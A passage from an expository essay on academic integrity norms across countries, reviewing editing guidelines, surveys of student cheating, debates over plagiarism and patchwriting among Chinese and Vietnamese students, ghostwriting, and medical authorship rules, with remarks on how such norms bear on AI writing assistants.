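Professionals who help others with texts already face this problem, and some have written codes for it. *Guidelines for editing research theses* (2019), from Australia's Institute of Professional Editors (IPEd), tells editors to restrict themselves to copyediting and proofreading. They may point out problems of content or structure, but may offer only examples or comments to guide the student. The student should get written approval from the principal supervisor, acknowledge the editing, and take final responsibility for the thesis. Daniels, of IPEd's academic editing committee, describes the changes in the 2025 edition as minor. They include a reminder about Australia's 2020 law on cheating services.

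Editors Canada's *Guidelines for Ethical Editing of Graduate Student Texts* (2024) are stricter in some respects. The supervisor must specify in writing what the editor may do, and has final authority. Editors should generally flag problems without fixing them, and phrase their queries so that the student does the thinking. They may write "Please clarify this sentence" but not "Do you mean X = Y?" Editors should not supply missing citations, because knowing how to cite is part of what the university is testing. An assistant that followed this code would tell the student that the reworded passage needs a source, and leave the student to add it.

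The client pays the editor in both countries, but doesn't decide alone. Monash University's *Professional editing guidelines* even require students to include their primary supervisor in all communication with the editor. This brings the assessor's side into the conversation, whereas it is absent when a student uses a chatbot. In New Zealand, the University of Canterbury's *Thesis Proofreading and Editing Guidelines* (2025) cover both AI tools and human help, so at least one university already applies the same set of rules to both.

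Other roles give the client more control. A speechwriter can leave nearly every decision to the minister, because the audience judges the policy, not the minister's prose. A tutor also works for the student, but writing the essay would not give the student what they came for, so a good tutor helps according to the student's aims. A translator changes every word but leaves the ideas to the author. This is usually harmless, except in a language course, where the translation may be what the assessor wants to test.

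A general assistant does all of these jobs, sometimes within one conversation, and the user can switch it between them with a single sentence. A human editor knows that the document is a thesis and can ask for the supervisor's letter before starting. An assistant often receives only two paragraphs and the instruction "make this better", which don't indicate whether the user wants an editor or a speechwriter.

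## How far students and teachers in different countries disagree

An assistant with no other context could guess a user's norms from their country. That would work only if people in the same country mostly agreed with each other and disagreed with people elsewhere. Researchers have surveyed students in dozens of countries and found large differences in how much students say they cheat, but much less evidence that students in different countries disagree about what is wrong.

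### What students do and what they think is right

In a survey of 7,213 economics and business undergraduates at 42 universities in 21 countries, published in 2010, an average of 62% admitted copying in exams. Students in eastern Europe were more likely to copy than those in southern Europe. Students in Scandinavia, the United States and the British Isles were less likely to, as were those in the two African countries, which surprised the researchers.

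The students were reporting a practice, and people often do things they believe are wrong, so these results don't show how integrity norms differ between countries. Suppose students in two countries all disapprove of copying, but in one of them a single invigilator watches four hundred candidates sitting shoulder to shoulder. Copying will probably be more common there. Exam copying is also a poor guide to the four practices, because a candidate who secretly reads a neighbour's answers isn't colluding with the neighbour, patchwriting or paying anyone.

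*Tolerance of Cheating* (Magnus, Polterovich and colleagues, 2002) came closer to measuring a norm because it asked students in Russia, the Netherlands, Israel and the United States what they thought of a cheating situation, rather than whether they had cheated. Students in Moscow and provincial Russia were more tolerant than American students. This is some of the best evidence that attitudes differ between countries, though it is more than twenty years old.

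But people can tolerate cheating without approving of it. Farahat (2022), in *Elements of academic integrity in a cross-cultural middle eastern educational system*, describes a study in southern Taiwan in which students were more willing to report a peer's cheating than a friend's. Presumably they thought they shouldn't betray a friend, not that friendship made cheating right. In a Pakistani study that Farahat also describes, almost half of the students considered academic dishonesty "unethical but acceptable". Researchers could reach opposite conclusions about whether these students share the official norm, depending on whether they asked if cheating is unethical or if it is acceptable.

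Figures from different surveys are hard to compare, even when they concern the same practice. Times Higher Education's *Cheating is rife in Russia, finds student survey* (2015) reports that one in seven of almost 3,000 Russian undergraduates readily admitted cheating in exams. That is far below the 62% average in the 21-country survey, which would be strange if Russian students were unusually tolerant of cheating. The two surveys probably asked different questions of different kinds of student, so they don't show whether Russian students copy less than others.

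### How much of the variation lies between countries

Two countries can have very different averages even when most of the variation is among students within each country. Ives and Cazan (2023) measured both kinds of variation in *Did the COVID-19 pandemic lead to an increase in academic misconduct*. They surveyed 414 students at 11 American universities and 480 at five Romanian ones, according to their method section (the abstract gives 484 and 410). They chose the two countries partly because some scholars believe eastern Europe has a stronger culture of academic dishonesty, perhaps inherited from communism.

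Students answered questions about the year before the pandemic and the year after it began. They estimated how many of their peers cheated, and counted how often they had seen peers cheat and had cheated themselves. For each question, Ives and Cazan calculated a statistic called eta squared:

η² = variation between the countries' averages ÷ total variation in all answers

If all the Americans gave one answer and all the Romanians another, η² would be 1. If the two averages were equal, it would be 0. As percentages, the results were:

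| Question | Cheating on exams | Cheating on assignments | Plagiarism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of peers believed to do it | 0.2% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Cases observed among peers | 4.2% | 1.4% | 7.5% |
| Times the student did it | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 3.2% |

Country accounted for less than a tenth of the variation on every question. The highest figure was for plagiarism that students had seen others commit. Students were not asked whether any of the behavior was wrong.

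Before the pandemic, Romanian students reported plagiarising 3.21 times a year on average and American students 0.09 times, a ratio of more than 30 to 1. Yet country accounted for only 3.2% of the variation, because the Romanians' answers differed so much from each other. Probably a few students reported a lot of plagiarism and most reported little or none. These results suggest that Romanian universities have more plagiarism to deal with, but that a student's country is a poor guide to whether that student plagiarises.

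The differences between countries also changed over time. Before the pandemic, Romanians reported more cheating on assignments than Americans (4.77 times against 3.19). After teaching moved online, Americans reported slightly more (4.59 against 4.06). When students were asked how many of their peers cheated in exams, the year explained 13% of the variation in their answers and the country 0.2%. Neither country's moral beliefs are likely to have changed so quickly, so the change in circumstances is a better explanation.

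Students' misconduct seems more closely tied to what they see their peers do than to the country they study in. In the same survey, how often students had seen their peers commit each kind of misconduct accounted for 14% to 31% of the variation in their own. A 2022 meta-analysis of 38 studies found a correlation of 0.37 between students' own cheating and how much they thought their peers cheated. Such correlations don't prove that students copy their peers, since students who cheat may notice cheating more or exaggerate it to excuse themselves.

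Farahat surveyed 939 students and graduates in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Jordan about the causes and forms of cheating. About 78% of the Egyptians thought parental pressure could lead to more cheating, compared with 70% of the Jordanians and 56% of the Saudis. Farahat attributes the higher Egyptian figure to fierce competition for places at Egyptian universities. Saudi students cheated more with electronic devices, which Farahat explains by their better phones and internet access. In all three countries, roughly 50% to 60% gave laziness as a reason for cheating. Farahat's explanations for the differences concern pressure and opportunity, and would make sense even if everyone in the three countries had the same idea of honesty.

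The most striking difference was in how many students said their teachers had helped them cheat: about 75% of Egyptians, 48% of Saudis and 40% of Jordanians. One can reasonably doubt whether a rule that teachers ignore is still the local norm, but the students who said yes evidently knew the official rule, since they accepted that the help was cheating. Farahat also reports some results inconsistently. The statistical table shows that Egyptians and Saudis differed in how they cheated, but the conclusion says they didn't, so one shouldn't rely on the smaller differences.

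People can also share a norm and break it for different reasons. *Cultural and psychological variables predicting academic dishonesty* covers 2,586 people in Pakistan, Israel, Italy, India, the United States, Peru, Romania, Ghana and Poland. They answered questionnaires on dishonesty, distress, perfectionism, self-control and how independent of others they felt, and the researchers tested a model of how these were related. The model fitted the data well in six countries, but not in Italy, India or Peru. Self-control predicted cheating, falsification and plagiarism in the United States, and distress was related to cheating only in Ghana.

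This is a reason not to assume that a programme against cheating will work equally well everywhere, but it isn't evidence of moral disagreement. The samples averaged fewer than 300 people per country, so a weak relationship could easily be statistically significant in one country and not in another by chance.

### Candour, translation and sampling

All these surveys rely on what students are willing to admit. In the Australian study mentioned earlier, indirect methods suggested that several times as many students had submitted bought assignments as admitted it. If students in another country were more candid, they could appear to cheat several times as much as Australians even if they cheated at the same rate. Candour may also depend on the norm itself, because people who think cheating is shameful have more reason to hide it. Ives and Cazan cite several studies that found no evidence that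 students distorted their answers to look good. That is reassuring about surveys in general, but it doesn't show that students in every country are equally candid.

Researchers can avoid relying on confessions by observing dishonesty directly. Behavioral Scientist's *Does Culture Shape Our Underlying Tendencies Toward Dishonesty?* describes a project in which more than 2,000 people in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States rolled dice and could earn more money by cheating. The researchers recruited both university students and people in coffee shops in each country, so they could compare groups within a country as well as between countries. But rolling dice isn't schoolwork, so the results can't show what people think about sharing homework.

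Translation can also create differences. Researchers surveying upper secondary students in six European countries wrote their questions in English and had them translated. They later found that French speakers could hardly tell the answer option for integrity courses from the one for lectures, so they had to merge the two.

The same researchers tested whether a set of questions about classmates' misconduct worked the same way in every country. The questions were related to each other in similar ways everywhere, so the researchers could study what else correlated with the answers. But they could not establish that students with the same view of their classmates would give the same score in each country. Ranking countries by their average scores assumes they would, but a higher average may only reflect how people there use the answer scale or what a translated word suggests to them.

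Wording matters even within one language. According to Farahat, direct questions about cheating are unacceptable in Pakistan, so the researchers there asked about "seeking help" in exams and "collaborating with others" on individual assignments. This may have produced franker answers, but a student might well approve of "collaborating" and disapprove of "cheating" without noticing that both words describe the same act.

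Finally, few of the samples represent a country. Ives and Cazan recruited students through a network of colleagues. Farahat chose countries partly for convenience and takes Saudi Arabia to represent the other Gulf states. Few people answer the surveys that have better sampling plans. If students who care about integrity answer in one country and students who enjoy questionnaires answer in another, the comparison will be misleading however many people take part.

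### Students and teachers in the same country

For *Grey zones and good practice* (2023), Goddiksen, Johansen and colleagues surveyed 1,639 undergraduates in Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovenia and French-speaking Switzerland in 2020. They tried harder than most researchers to sample properly, drawing degree programmes at random in most countries, but only about 2% to 3% of the invited students answered (9% in Ireland). They asked whether certain actions broke "the rules and regulations that apply to you", and students could answer that the rules were unclear or that it depended on the situation.

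The answers differed between countries by more than chance would explain, but the differences were generally small and followed no consistent pattern. Students in every country were confused. According to *Grey zones and good practice*, almost half of students had been unsure at least once in the past year how to cite sources ethically, and about a third had been unsure how to work with others ethically.

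How strict students seemed also depended on how they were asked. When Goddiksen and colleagues described copying a short paragraph with a reference but no quotation marks, 78% of students said it broke the rules. The researchers also showed students a worse case, an actual paragraph that a friend had copied with neither quotation marks nor a reference. Only about 53% called this unacceptable, and one in four found it acceptable. The questions differ slightly, since one is about rules and the other about what is acceptable, but many students who knew the rule probably failed to recognise a case of it. If one team had asked the general question in Denmark and another had shown the paragraph in Portugal, they might have reported a cultural difference that didn't exist.

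Teachers and students can disagree more than students in different countries do. In three projects between 2010 and 2019, researchers surveyed 5,356 students and 1,173 teachers in 38 European and Eurasian countries about integrity policies. When asked about a hypothetical assignment with 40% of its text copied word for word without acknowledgement, 94% of the teachers and 88% of the students called it plagiarism. When the student had changed a few words, the figures fell to 78% and 56%. Just over half of the teachers would have penalised the altered version, compared with about a third of the students.

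Some of that gap may come from the samples. Poland supplied 633 of the students, while no teachers answered from Denmark, Sweden, Luxembourg or Spain. But students and teachers also disagreed within countries. In the United Kingdom, 41% of teachers but only 7% of students chose inappropriate collusion as a reason for plagiarism.

Enforcement also varies within countries. Many German universities leave misconduct decisions to individual professors. In Sweden, the researchers found that teachers often bypassed the formal process, led by the head of the university, because it was so cumbersome. Across the 38 countries, 46% of teachers disagreed that colleagues followed the procedures consistently, and 17% agreed. A student whose professor never reports close copying may conclude that it is allowed, while another student at the same university gets a zero for it.

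This makes a national norm difficult for an assistant to follow, because it would have to decide whether the teachers' view or the students' view counts as the norm. If the assessor's community has the best claim to set the rules, the teachers' view should normally prevail. But most researchers survey students, who would then be the wrong people to ask.

### Students who move abroad

Students who study abroad can help show whether people keep their old norms or learn those of their new university. In a review of the evidence for TEQSA, Curtis, of the University of Western Australia, answered "No!" to the question of whether international students cheat more than domestic ones.

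The evidence on whether international students cheat more than domestic students is mixed. Several Australian studies found that the two groups plagiarise at similar rates. But the two largest studies of contract cheating both found more of it among international students, who are also overrepresented in misconduct cases. Curtis accepts that international students may sometimes have higher rates of misconduct.

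Difficulty with English is a more likely explanation than different norms. In both of the large studies, speaking English as an additional language predicted contract cheating better than being an international student did. The two groups only partly overlap, since some domestic students grew up speaking other languages and some international students grew up speaking English. This suggests that some students cheat because they find it hard to write assignments in a second language, whatever they believe about cheating.

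Markers' suspicion of international students may also explain some of the misconduct cases. Before universities had text-matching software, markers could easily spot a fluent copied paragraph in an essay with shaky English, but the same paragraph didn't stand out in a native speaker's essay. Some of those markers are still teaching, and may still watch international students more closely. Their suspicion can't explain the survey results, which didn't depend on anyone being caught.

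Students also seem to adapt quickly. According to Curtis, international students often learn local expectations within a semester. In two studies that found little difference in plagiarism, the Asian students had already spent at least a semester in Australia. This fits the idea that norms depend largely on the institution, and supports following the rules of the course rather than those of the student's home country.

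This doesn't quite prove that moving to Australia changed the students' views. Students who choose to go abroad may already have differed from their classmates at home, and could have agreed with Australian norms all along. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question the same students before they moved and again some months later.

Students arriving from abroad may need to be taught the local rules more than persuaded to follow them. Chinese students who come straight from school may have learned less about citation than AustralStudents have, and those who come from a Chinese university may have seen more tolerance of plagiarism and collusion. Curtis recommends teaching the local rules early, but warns against applying these generalisations to individuals, because practices vary greatly among institutions in the same country and can change fast.

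### Surveys about AI

Students' views about AI might differ more between countries, because universities have had less time to agree on rules. *Higher education students' perceptions of ChatGPT* (Ravšelj, Keržič and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey so far, covered 23,218 students from 109 countries and territories in early 2024. The students mainly used ChatGPT to brainstorm, summarise texts and find research articles. They worried that it would encourage cheating and plagiarism, and agreed that AI needs regulation at every level.

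Like the universities' agreement on honesty and fairness, this agreement leaves open what the rules should say. One student may want their university to ban AI from essays, while another wants a rule that protects their right to use it. The figures on use don't show which rules students want either. Students might brainstorm with ChatGPT because they consider it acceptable, because their teachers allow it or because it works well.

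Ravšelj and colleagues found that perceptions varied with geography and social background. But their survey covered 23,218 students in 109 countries and territories, an average of only about 213 each, so it is better suited to comparing large groups of countries than individual ones. Scimex's *How do students feel about ChatGPT?* notes that the survey doesn't track students' views over time and that researchers should include more students from low-income countries. The students answered more than a year before companies introduced study modes.

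Ravšelj and colleagues list three smaller international surveys. One included 921 students in Asia, another 1,601 students in Brazil, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and a third 2,240 students in Arab countries. The first two covered topics such as use, capabilities and satisfaction, but not regulation. In the third, students' perceptions depended on their country, but also on their age, type of university and recent marks.

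Researchers could test whether countries disagree about AI in coursework by giving teachers and students in each country the same short cases. For example, in one case an AI assistant outlines an essay and the student writes it, and in another the assistant writes the essay and the student discloses this. For each case, the researchers would need to ask separately whether the course allows it, whether it is wrong, and whether the respondent has done it. Most of the surveys above cover only one of these questions.

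### Which practices people really disagree about

Students agree most about paying someone else to write an assignment. In Goddiksen and colleagues' survey, 93% said this broke the rules, and more than 70% of the upper secondary students in six countries called it a serious violation. Surprisingly, undergraduates who had taken a course on academic integrity were less likely to say that it broke the rules (an estimated 85%, against 94% of the others). Even so, most people in these countries who buy essays know they are breaking a rule. If more students buy essays in one country than in another, the reason is more likely to be opportunity, pressure or enforcement than a different view of right and wrong. All of these students were in Europe, so their answers are not enough to establish what students or freelance writers in Nairobi think.

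Views are more divided on unpaid help, even though TEQSA's definition of contract cheating includes unpaid work. Goddiksen and colleagues asked students about undisclosed, extensive help from another student or a family member. An estimated 59% of those who hadn't taken an online session on integrity said it broke the rules, compared with 73% of those who had. "Extensive help" is vaguer than paying someone to write the whole assignment, so some students may have pictured minor help, such as a parent checking the spelling. Of the upper secondary students, 72% had accepted help from friends or family on work they were supposed to do alone.

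People disagree a lot about patchwriting, but mostly within countries. Goddiksen and colleagues asked students about changing 10% of the words in a short paragraph and citing the source. About half considered this a violation, and only 13% said the rules were unclear or that it depended on the situation. Values don't explain all of the disagreement, since students who had attended a lecture or course on integrity were less likely to accept an uncited paragraph with a few synonyms. But better teaching wouldn't remove the disagreement entirely, because scholars who understand the issue well also disagree about whether cited patchwriting is misconduct.

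These surveys contain very little about ghostwriting outside assessment, such as ministers' speeches, because the researchers asked students only about schoolwork. In the closest question, they asked upper secondary students whether they had named classmates as co-authors of group work to which those classmates hadn't contributed. Just over half said they had, but practice varied by country, and the share was 77% in Denmark, which has a reputation for little exam cheating.

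National norms are most likely to differ on collusion. Curtis cites research linking students' views on whether it is acceptable to work together on assessed tasks to whether their culture is individualist or collectivist. But these broad labels are unreliable. Farahat describes a five-country comparison in which Saudi Arabia and South Korea, both supposedly collectivist, used much less cooperative learning than the United States.

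Students in science, technology and medicine were more likely than others to think they could compare answers to an individual assignment before handing it in, while differences between the seven European countries were relatively small. Universities in the same country can also have opposite default rules, as Harvard and Carnegie Mellon do. The course and the discipline are therefore likely to matter more than the country for a student who wants to merge two solutions.

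## Paraphrase, shared work and ghostwriting across traditions

European undergraduates' views on patchwriting vary more within countries than between them. But teachers at English-speaking universities have often believed that Chinese students copy because they grew up in a culture that accepts it. If those teachers are right, an assistant that asks everyone to cite their sources is spreading a Western custom. Linguists and language teachers have argued since the 1990s about whether culture explains copying, mostly in relation to Chinese and Vietnamese students.

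### Is plagiarism a Western idea?

Scollon (1995), in *Plagiarism and ideology*, argued that the concept of plagiarism assumes that independent, rational individuals originate what they say. This view of communication has been dominant in Europe since the Enlightenment, and Scollon, a linguist working in Hong Kong, thought it was too simple. Scollon drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who distinguished three roles a speaker can play. The animator utters the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person whose position they express. A newsreader is usually only the animator, while a teacher who forbids plagiarism expects the student to be all three.

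A European origin would not make rules based on the picture wrong for everyone else. Competitive written exams began in imperial China, but that isn't a reason for British universities to give them up. But if Scollon is right, students who grew up with a different picture could break the rules without meaning to deceive anyone.

In *Borrowing Others' Words* (1996), the applied linguist Alastair Pennycook recalls marking a short biography of Abraham Lincoln by a first-year student at Xiangtan University in China. The prose was simple but suspiciously correct. The student openly explained that he knew the text by heart, and felt fortunate that Pennycook had asked for something already in his head. But he also felt that he had not really done the task, because Pennycook had told the class to do some research first.

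Pennycook also interviewed Hong Kong students accused of plagiarism. *CCR 720* (2009), a graduate student's notes on the article, lists their complaints. The students said their schools had not prepared them to write without borrowing, and their instructors used other people's material in class without citing it. Teachers also told them that borrowing showed they hadn't learned the subject, though they had successfully learned languages and other subjects by borrowing. Pennycook concluded that many responses to supposed plagiarism were "pedagogically unsound and intellectually arrogant", and asked teachers to be flexible about what they counted as plagiarism.

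These students had a reason to defend themselves, and their complaints are mostly about fairness. Calling an instructor a hypocrite for not citing sources only makes sense if instructors ought to cite them. The interviews are therefore good evidence that the students were badly prepared, but weaker evidence that they rejected the norm.

VietNamNet's *Students' mindset stifles writing skills and creativity* describes a clearer case of a different understanding. A professor in his first year of teaching Vietnamese students received many exam papers containing uncited passages from books and websites. One student insisted that he had not reproduced anything, because he had spent time memorizing the paragraphs before writing them down. He seems to have thought that copying means skipping the work of learning, while the professor thought it means using someone's words without crediting them, so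 both could have condemned copying and still disagreed about this paper.

### Replies from China and Vietnam

In 2005 Colin Sowden applied the cultural argument to multilingual students in general. According to Tran, Hogg and Marshall's *Understanding postgraduate students' perceptions of plagiarism* (2022), he argued that these students' practices, such as owning knowledge communally and reproducing texts, conflicted with Western values about plagiarism.

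Dilin Liu, who had studied in China until graduate school, replied the same year. Liu could not recall any teacher saying that it was acceptable to hand in other people's writing, and remembered many warnings against it. Liu also pointed to the Chinese language, whose two terms for plagiarism literally mean "rob and steal" and "copy and steal", according to *China* (2006), a blog post that reproduces part of the reply. Liu traced the first term to the Tang dynasty, when the poet Liu Zongyuan (773–819) used it to deplore scholars who plagiarised. In 2006 Phan Le Ha made a similar argument about Vietnam, saying that plagiarism was unacceptable there and unrelated to students' habit of memorising texts.

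Liu and Phan refute the claim that these cultures have no concept of plagiarism. But one scholar's memories of school can't establish what teachers across China say, and a Tang poet's contempt for literary thieves doesn't show whether a modern student may keep half of someone's sentence when paraphrasing.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Education on plagiarism*, looked for better evidence in Chinese writing textbooks. Of the 454 they collected, 187 mentioned plagiarism. They analysed 60 books on academic writing published between 1990 and 2021. The textbook writers defined plagiarism much as English-speaking universities do, as using other people's words or ideas without indicating the source. They also condemned it fiercely, in one book as "the most abominable behaviour of an educated person".

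The Chinese textbook writers were mainly concerned with deliberate, large-scale copying, and they advised students to be honest, choose a fresh topic and annotate sources. A few listed "changing a few insignificant words" as a form of plagiarism, but none of the 60 books gave an example. Princeton, by contrast, gives students a booklet that prints a source next to a paraphrase that follows it too closely, and explains what is wrong. Chinese universities also commonly check theses with software and pass those below a set percentage of matching text, typically between 15% and 30%. Li and colleagues suggest that such thresholds encourage an imprecise idea of plagiarism. A student could easily conclude from them that a little copying is acceptable.

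More than half of the original 454 books did not mention plagiarism, so the 60 probably overstate how much Chinese students read about it. Still, this is the most useful evidence in the debate, because it shows how both sides could be partly right. Chinese teachers and writers do condemn plagiarism, as Liu says, but students can still arrive at an English-speaking university without having learned what counts as plagiarism there, as Pennycook says.

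Some people in these countries apply the same standard as Princeton. In VietNamNet's *Plagiarism or unprofessional quoting decision stirs debate*, Tran Duy Quy, a former head of Vietnam's Institute of Agricultural Genetics, says that changing several words of someone's work without showing the source must count as plagiarism. An assistant that accepted uncited patchwriting from Vietnamese users out of respect for their culture would give them worse advice than this Vietnamese scientist would.

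### Asking the students

Maxwell, Curtis and Vardanega (2008), in *Does culture influence understanding and perceived seriousness of plagiarism?*, compared 152 Australian and 90 Asian undergraduates at two Australian universities. Each student read seven scenarios, all of which the researchers regarded as plagiarism, and said whether they agreed. These are the percentages who said yes:

| Scenario | Australian students | Asian students |
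| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying someone's assignment without their knowledge | 99% | 90% |
| Copying a source word for word without naming it | 95% | 93% |
| Copying another student's assignment with their knowledge | 89% | 81% |
| Submitting an assignment that a third party wrote | 76% | 60% |
| Paraphrasing a source without naming it | 67% | 64% |
| Copying word for word and naming the source, but presenting the text as a paraphrase | 28% | 31% |
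| Submitting one assignment for two courses | 8% | 22% |

Overall, the two groups recognised plagiarism about equally often, in roughly two thirds of cases. Their average ratings of how serious the scenarios were also nearly matched, at 2.20 and 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 3. The differences between scenarios were much larger than the differences between the groups. The groups nearly agreed on copying and paraphrase, where they should have differed most if the cultural argument were right.

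The largest gap was on ghostwritten assignments. Both groups rated submitting one as fairly serious (2.6 and 2.4). Some students may have thought it was wrong but not "plagiarism", since the ghostwriter had agreed to it. With seven comparisons, one gap of this size could also be partly due to chance.

The Asian students were on average half a year further into their degrees than the Australians, so they may already have learned the local rules. Maxwell and colleagues also grouped students from China, Japan, Indonesia and the Philippines as sharing a Confucian tradition, which could hide differences between them.

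Tran and colleagues surveyed 207 postgraduates at a New Zealand university, of whom 72 had taken their previous degree in Vietnam and 135 in New Zealand. About 95% of all the students agreed that plagiarism was deceitful and 91% that it was stealing, and the two groups' attitudes on such questions did not differ significantly. Both groups considered direct copying the worst form. But the New Zealand-educated students took plagiarism more seriously overall, by a little over half a standard deviation. They considered reusing one's own work the least serious form, while the Vietnamese-educated students chose patchwriting.

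This suggests that the two groups shared the value but disagreed about how it applied to close paraphrase. The same survey found a smaller gap between doctoral and master's students, so experience with academic writing may explain part of the difference.

Other studies found larger differences. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 2,500 students at British and Australian universities, in which those educated in China and Southeast Asia took poor referencing less seriously than those educated in Europe or Australia. In another survey, American undergraduates were more likely than Japanese ones to consider plagiarism unethical. So culture may make a difference, but prior education is at least as good an explanation, because students who have never had to reference anything have little reason to take poor referencing seriously.

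Hyland's *Dealing with plagiarism when giving feedback* studied teachers' written comments on second-language students' work. Some teachers were reluctant to raise plagiarism because they knew it is partly a Western concept. They only hinted at it, and their students misunderstood them. An assistant that guessed a user's culture and softened its advice about citation could easily cause the same confusion.

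### Patchwriting as a stage in learning

Howard argued in 1995 that patchwriting, in which students borrow an expert's sentence, change what they can and keep the rest, can have a positive motive. Students who are new to a subject don't yet command its vocabulary or fully understand what they read, and patchwriting helps them begin to learn how people in the field write. Teachers usually explain plagiarism by a lack of ethics or ignorance of citation rules, and Howard pointed out that both explanations assume the student lacks something. On Howard's account, patchwriting is a stage that most academic writers go through, and a teacher should respond to it with teaching before punishment.

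Suppose a historian called Reyes wrote the first of these invented sentences, and a student has to use it in an essay:

- Source: "Rural railways collapsed not because villagers stopped travelling but because buses began to stop at their doors."
- Patchwritten version: "Country railways failed not because villagers ceased travelling but because buses started to halt at their doors."
- Acceptable paraphrase: "Reyes blames competition for the decline of rural rail. People made as many journeys as before, but a bus would pick them up at home."

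The patchwriter has replaced five words or phrases and kept the structure. They could have done this without noticing that Reyes is making an argument about competition. To write the last version, a student has to see that the number of journeys stayed the same while the means of transport changed. Adding Reyes's name to the patchwritten version would credit the idea to Reyes, but it wouldn't show whether the student had understood it.

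If a student asks an assistant to reword Reyes's sentence, the assistant can produce something like the acceptable paraphrase in a few seconds. The student then skips the patchwriting stage, and an attentive teacher can no longer use patchwriting to see which sentences the student found hard.

Whether students lose much by this depends on how much patchwriting teaches them, which is uncertain. Pecorari writes in *Plagiarism and English for academic purposes* that after some 35 years of research, questions about the causes of plagiarism remain open and there is little solid evidence about effective teaching. Some students may patchwrite for years without improving.

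An assistant could help a student through this stage instead of paraphrasing for them. It could ask the student to put the source away, explain the point from memory, and then compare the explanation with the original. An experienced researcher who only needs help with English has no use for this exercise, but still has to cite the source.

Disagreement about patchwriting is mostly about how original readers expect the wording to be, which varies by type of text as well as by place. Scientists reuse stock phrases to describe standard laboratory methods, and few readers expect original wording for a step such as heating a sample. A literature teacher may expect every sentence to be the student's own. Hardly anyone on either side defends presenting another person's idea as one's own to a reader who will believe it.

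### Shared work

Disciplines differ over shared work partly because their students share different things. Chemistry lab partners measure the same sample, so their data should match, and an instructor who wants individual work will ask for separate reports. Mathematics instructors often let students discuss a problem as long as each writes up the proof alone. In an essay course, the instructor may want to assess the plan itself, so discussing it in detail can be more of a problem. A programming instructor may require students to work in pairs on one project and forbid it on the next.

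Practice also varies between institutions in the same country. Stephens, Absolum and colleagues (2024) surveyed 4,493 undergraduates at seven New Zealand institutions for *Academic Misconduct Among Undergraduates Across Aotearoa*. The most common form of misconduct was working together on an assignment, and 30.3% of students admitted they had done so in the past year. The rate ranged from 12.4% to 35.1% across the institutions. Earlier surveys at a single New Zealand university, in 2012 and 2017, found that about 62% of students had colluded on an assignment.

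These figures don't show that attitudes differ this much within New Zealand. The surveys used different questions, response rates at the seven institutions ranged from 4.4% to 28.7%, and one institution had many more students over 35 than the others. Students at an institution that sets mostly group projects also have fewer chances to break a rule against collaboration. But researchers who compared one New Zealand university with one foreign university could find a large "national" difference just because of which New Zealand university they chose.

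Some evidence suggests that students in different countries feel differently about helping classmates. Curtis cites research in which students from collectivist cultures that are more deferential to authority were more influenced by how much they thought their peers cheated. This could be because loyalty to the group matters more to them, or because they have more reason to believe that a practice is acceptable when everyone around them does it. Neither explanation implies that they would defy an instructor who had clearly asked for individual work.

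In the survey by Maxwell and colleagues, large majorities of both groups said that copying another student's assignment was plagiarism even if that student knew about it. If Asian students generally believed that a duty to share answers with friends overrides the assessor's rules, the gap between the groups would probably have been wider.

Shared work involves a conflict between loyalty to a friend and fairness to the rest of the class, and people in any country may resolve it differently. But much of the disagreement would disappear if instructors said what they wanted.

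### When the audience accepts a ghostwriter

Goffman's three roles help explain why ghostwriting is acceptable in some settings. When a minister gives a speech, the speechwriter is the author, who chooses the words. The minister is both the animator, who speaks them, and the principal, who is committed to them. Listeners want to know what the minister will do, so they need the minister to be committed to the speech, even if someone else wrote it. A minister who later said "I didn't write that" would still be responsible for any promises made in the speech.

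A memoir is slightly different because readers also care about the life it describes. Andre Agassi wrote *Open* (2009) with the journalist J. R. Moehringer. He thanks Moehringer in the book, but Moehringer's name is not on the cover. The memories were Agassi's, though any readers who believed he had polished every sentence himself were wrong. They would have better grounds for complaint if Moehringer had invented events in Agassi's life.

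Thesis examiners, by contrast, need to know who the author is. A candidate may sincerely believe every word of a ghostwritten chapter, and so be its principal, without having shown any ability to do research.

Language help falls between speeches and ghostwritten theses, and lecturers disagree about it even within one country. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one British academic defends not allowing "proofreading" of work for taught courses, and says the word usually means copy-editing. A colleague had objected that students often understand the key concepts of their discipline but lack the English to express them. Möller (2023), in *University students' and staff's perceptions of third-party writing assistance and plagiarism*, similarly starts from the idea that if plagiarism results from weak writing skills, it seems reasonable for students to seek help. These lecturers could agree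 about honesty and still disagree about whether a degree in economics should certify a student's English. An assistant that rewrites the student's sentences misleads the examiner if the degree should certify English. Otherwise, the assistant is doing something closer to translation.

### Guest and ghost authors in medicine

Doctors use research papers to choose treatments, so they need to know who is responsible for a paper and who might profit from it. A ghost author is someone who did enough work to be listed as an author but isn't, while an honorary or guest author is listed without having done enough. The two often occur together, as when a drug company has a paper drafted and a well-known professor signs it. Documents from lawsuits over hormone therapy showed that the drug company Wyeth had used a communications firm to prepare articles that appeared under academics' names. Readers who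 thought these academics were independent authors could not take the company's interest into account when judging the articles.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four conditions for authorship, all of which an author must meet:

1. They made a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. They drafted the work or critically revised its intellectual content.
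3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says that obtaining funding or running the laboratory isn't enough for authorship, so a laboratory head who only signs papers doesn't qualify. A hired writer who only improved the text doesn't qualify either, but belongs in the acknowledgements. ICMJE also says that a chatbot can't be an author, since it can't be responsible for the work. Under these rules, researchers may use an AI assistant to draft prose, as long as they check it, take responsibility for it and tell the journal how they used it.

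Many published papers break authorship rules. Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues surveyed 896 corresponding authors about articles published in six leading medical journals in 2008, and 630 replied. In *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (2011), they reported that 21% of the articles had honorary authors, ghost authors or both, down from 29% in 1996. Honorary authors were more common (17.6% of articles) than ghost authors (7.9%). The true figures may be higher, since the corresponding authors were reporting on their own papers.

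There is less evidence from different countries. Marušić, Bošnjak and Jerončić (2011) combined 14 surveys in *A systematic review of research on the meaning, ethics and practices of authorship across scholarly disciplines*. On average, 29% of researchers said they or others they knew of had experienced misuse of authorship. The average was 55% in four surveys from France, South Africa, India and Bangladesh, compared with 23% in surveys from the United States, Britain and international journals.

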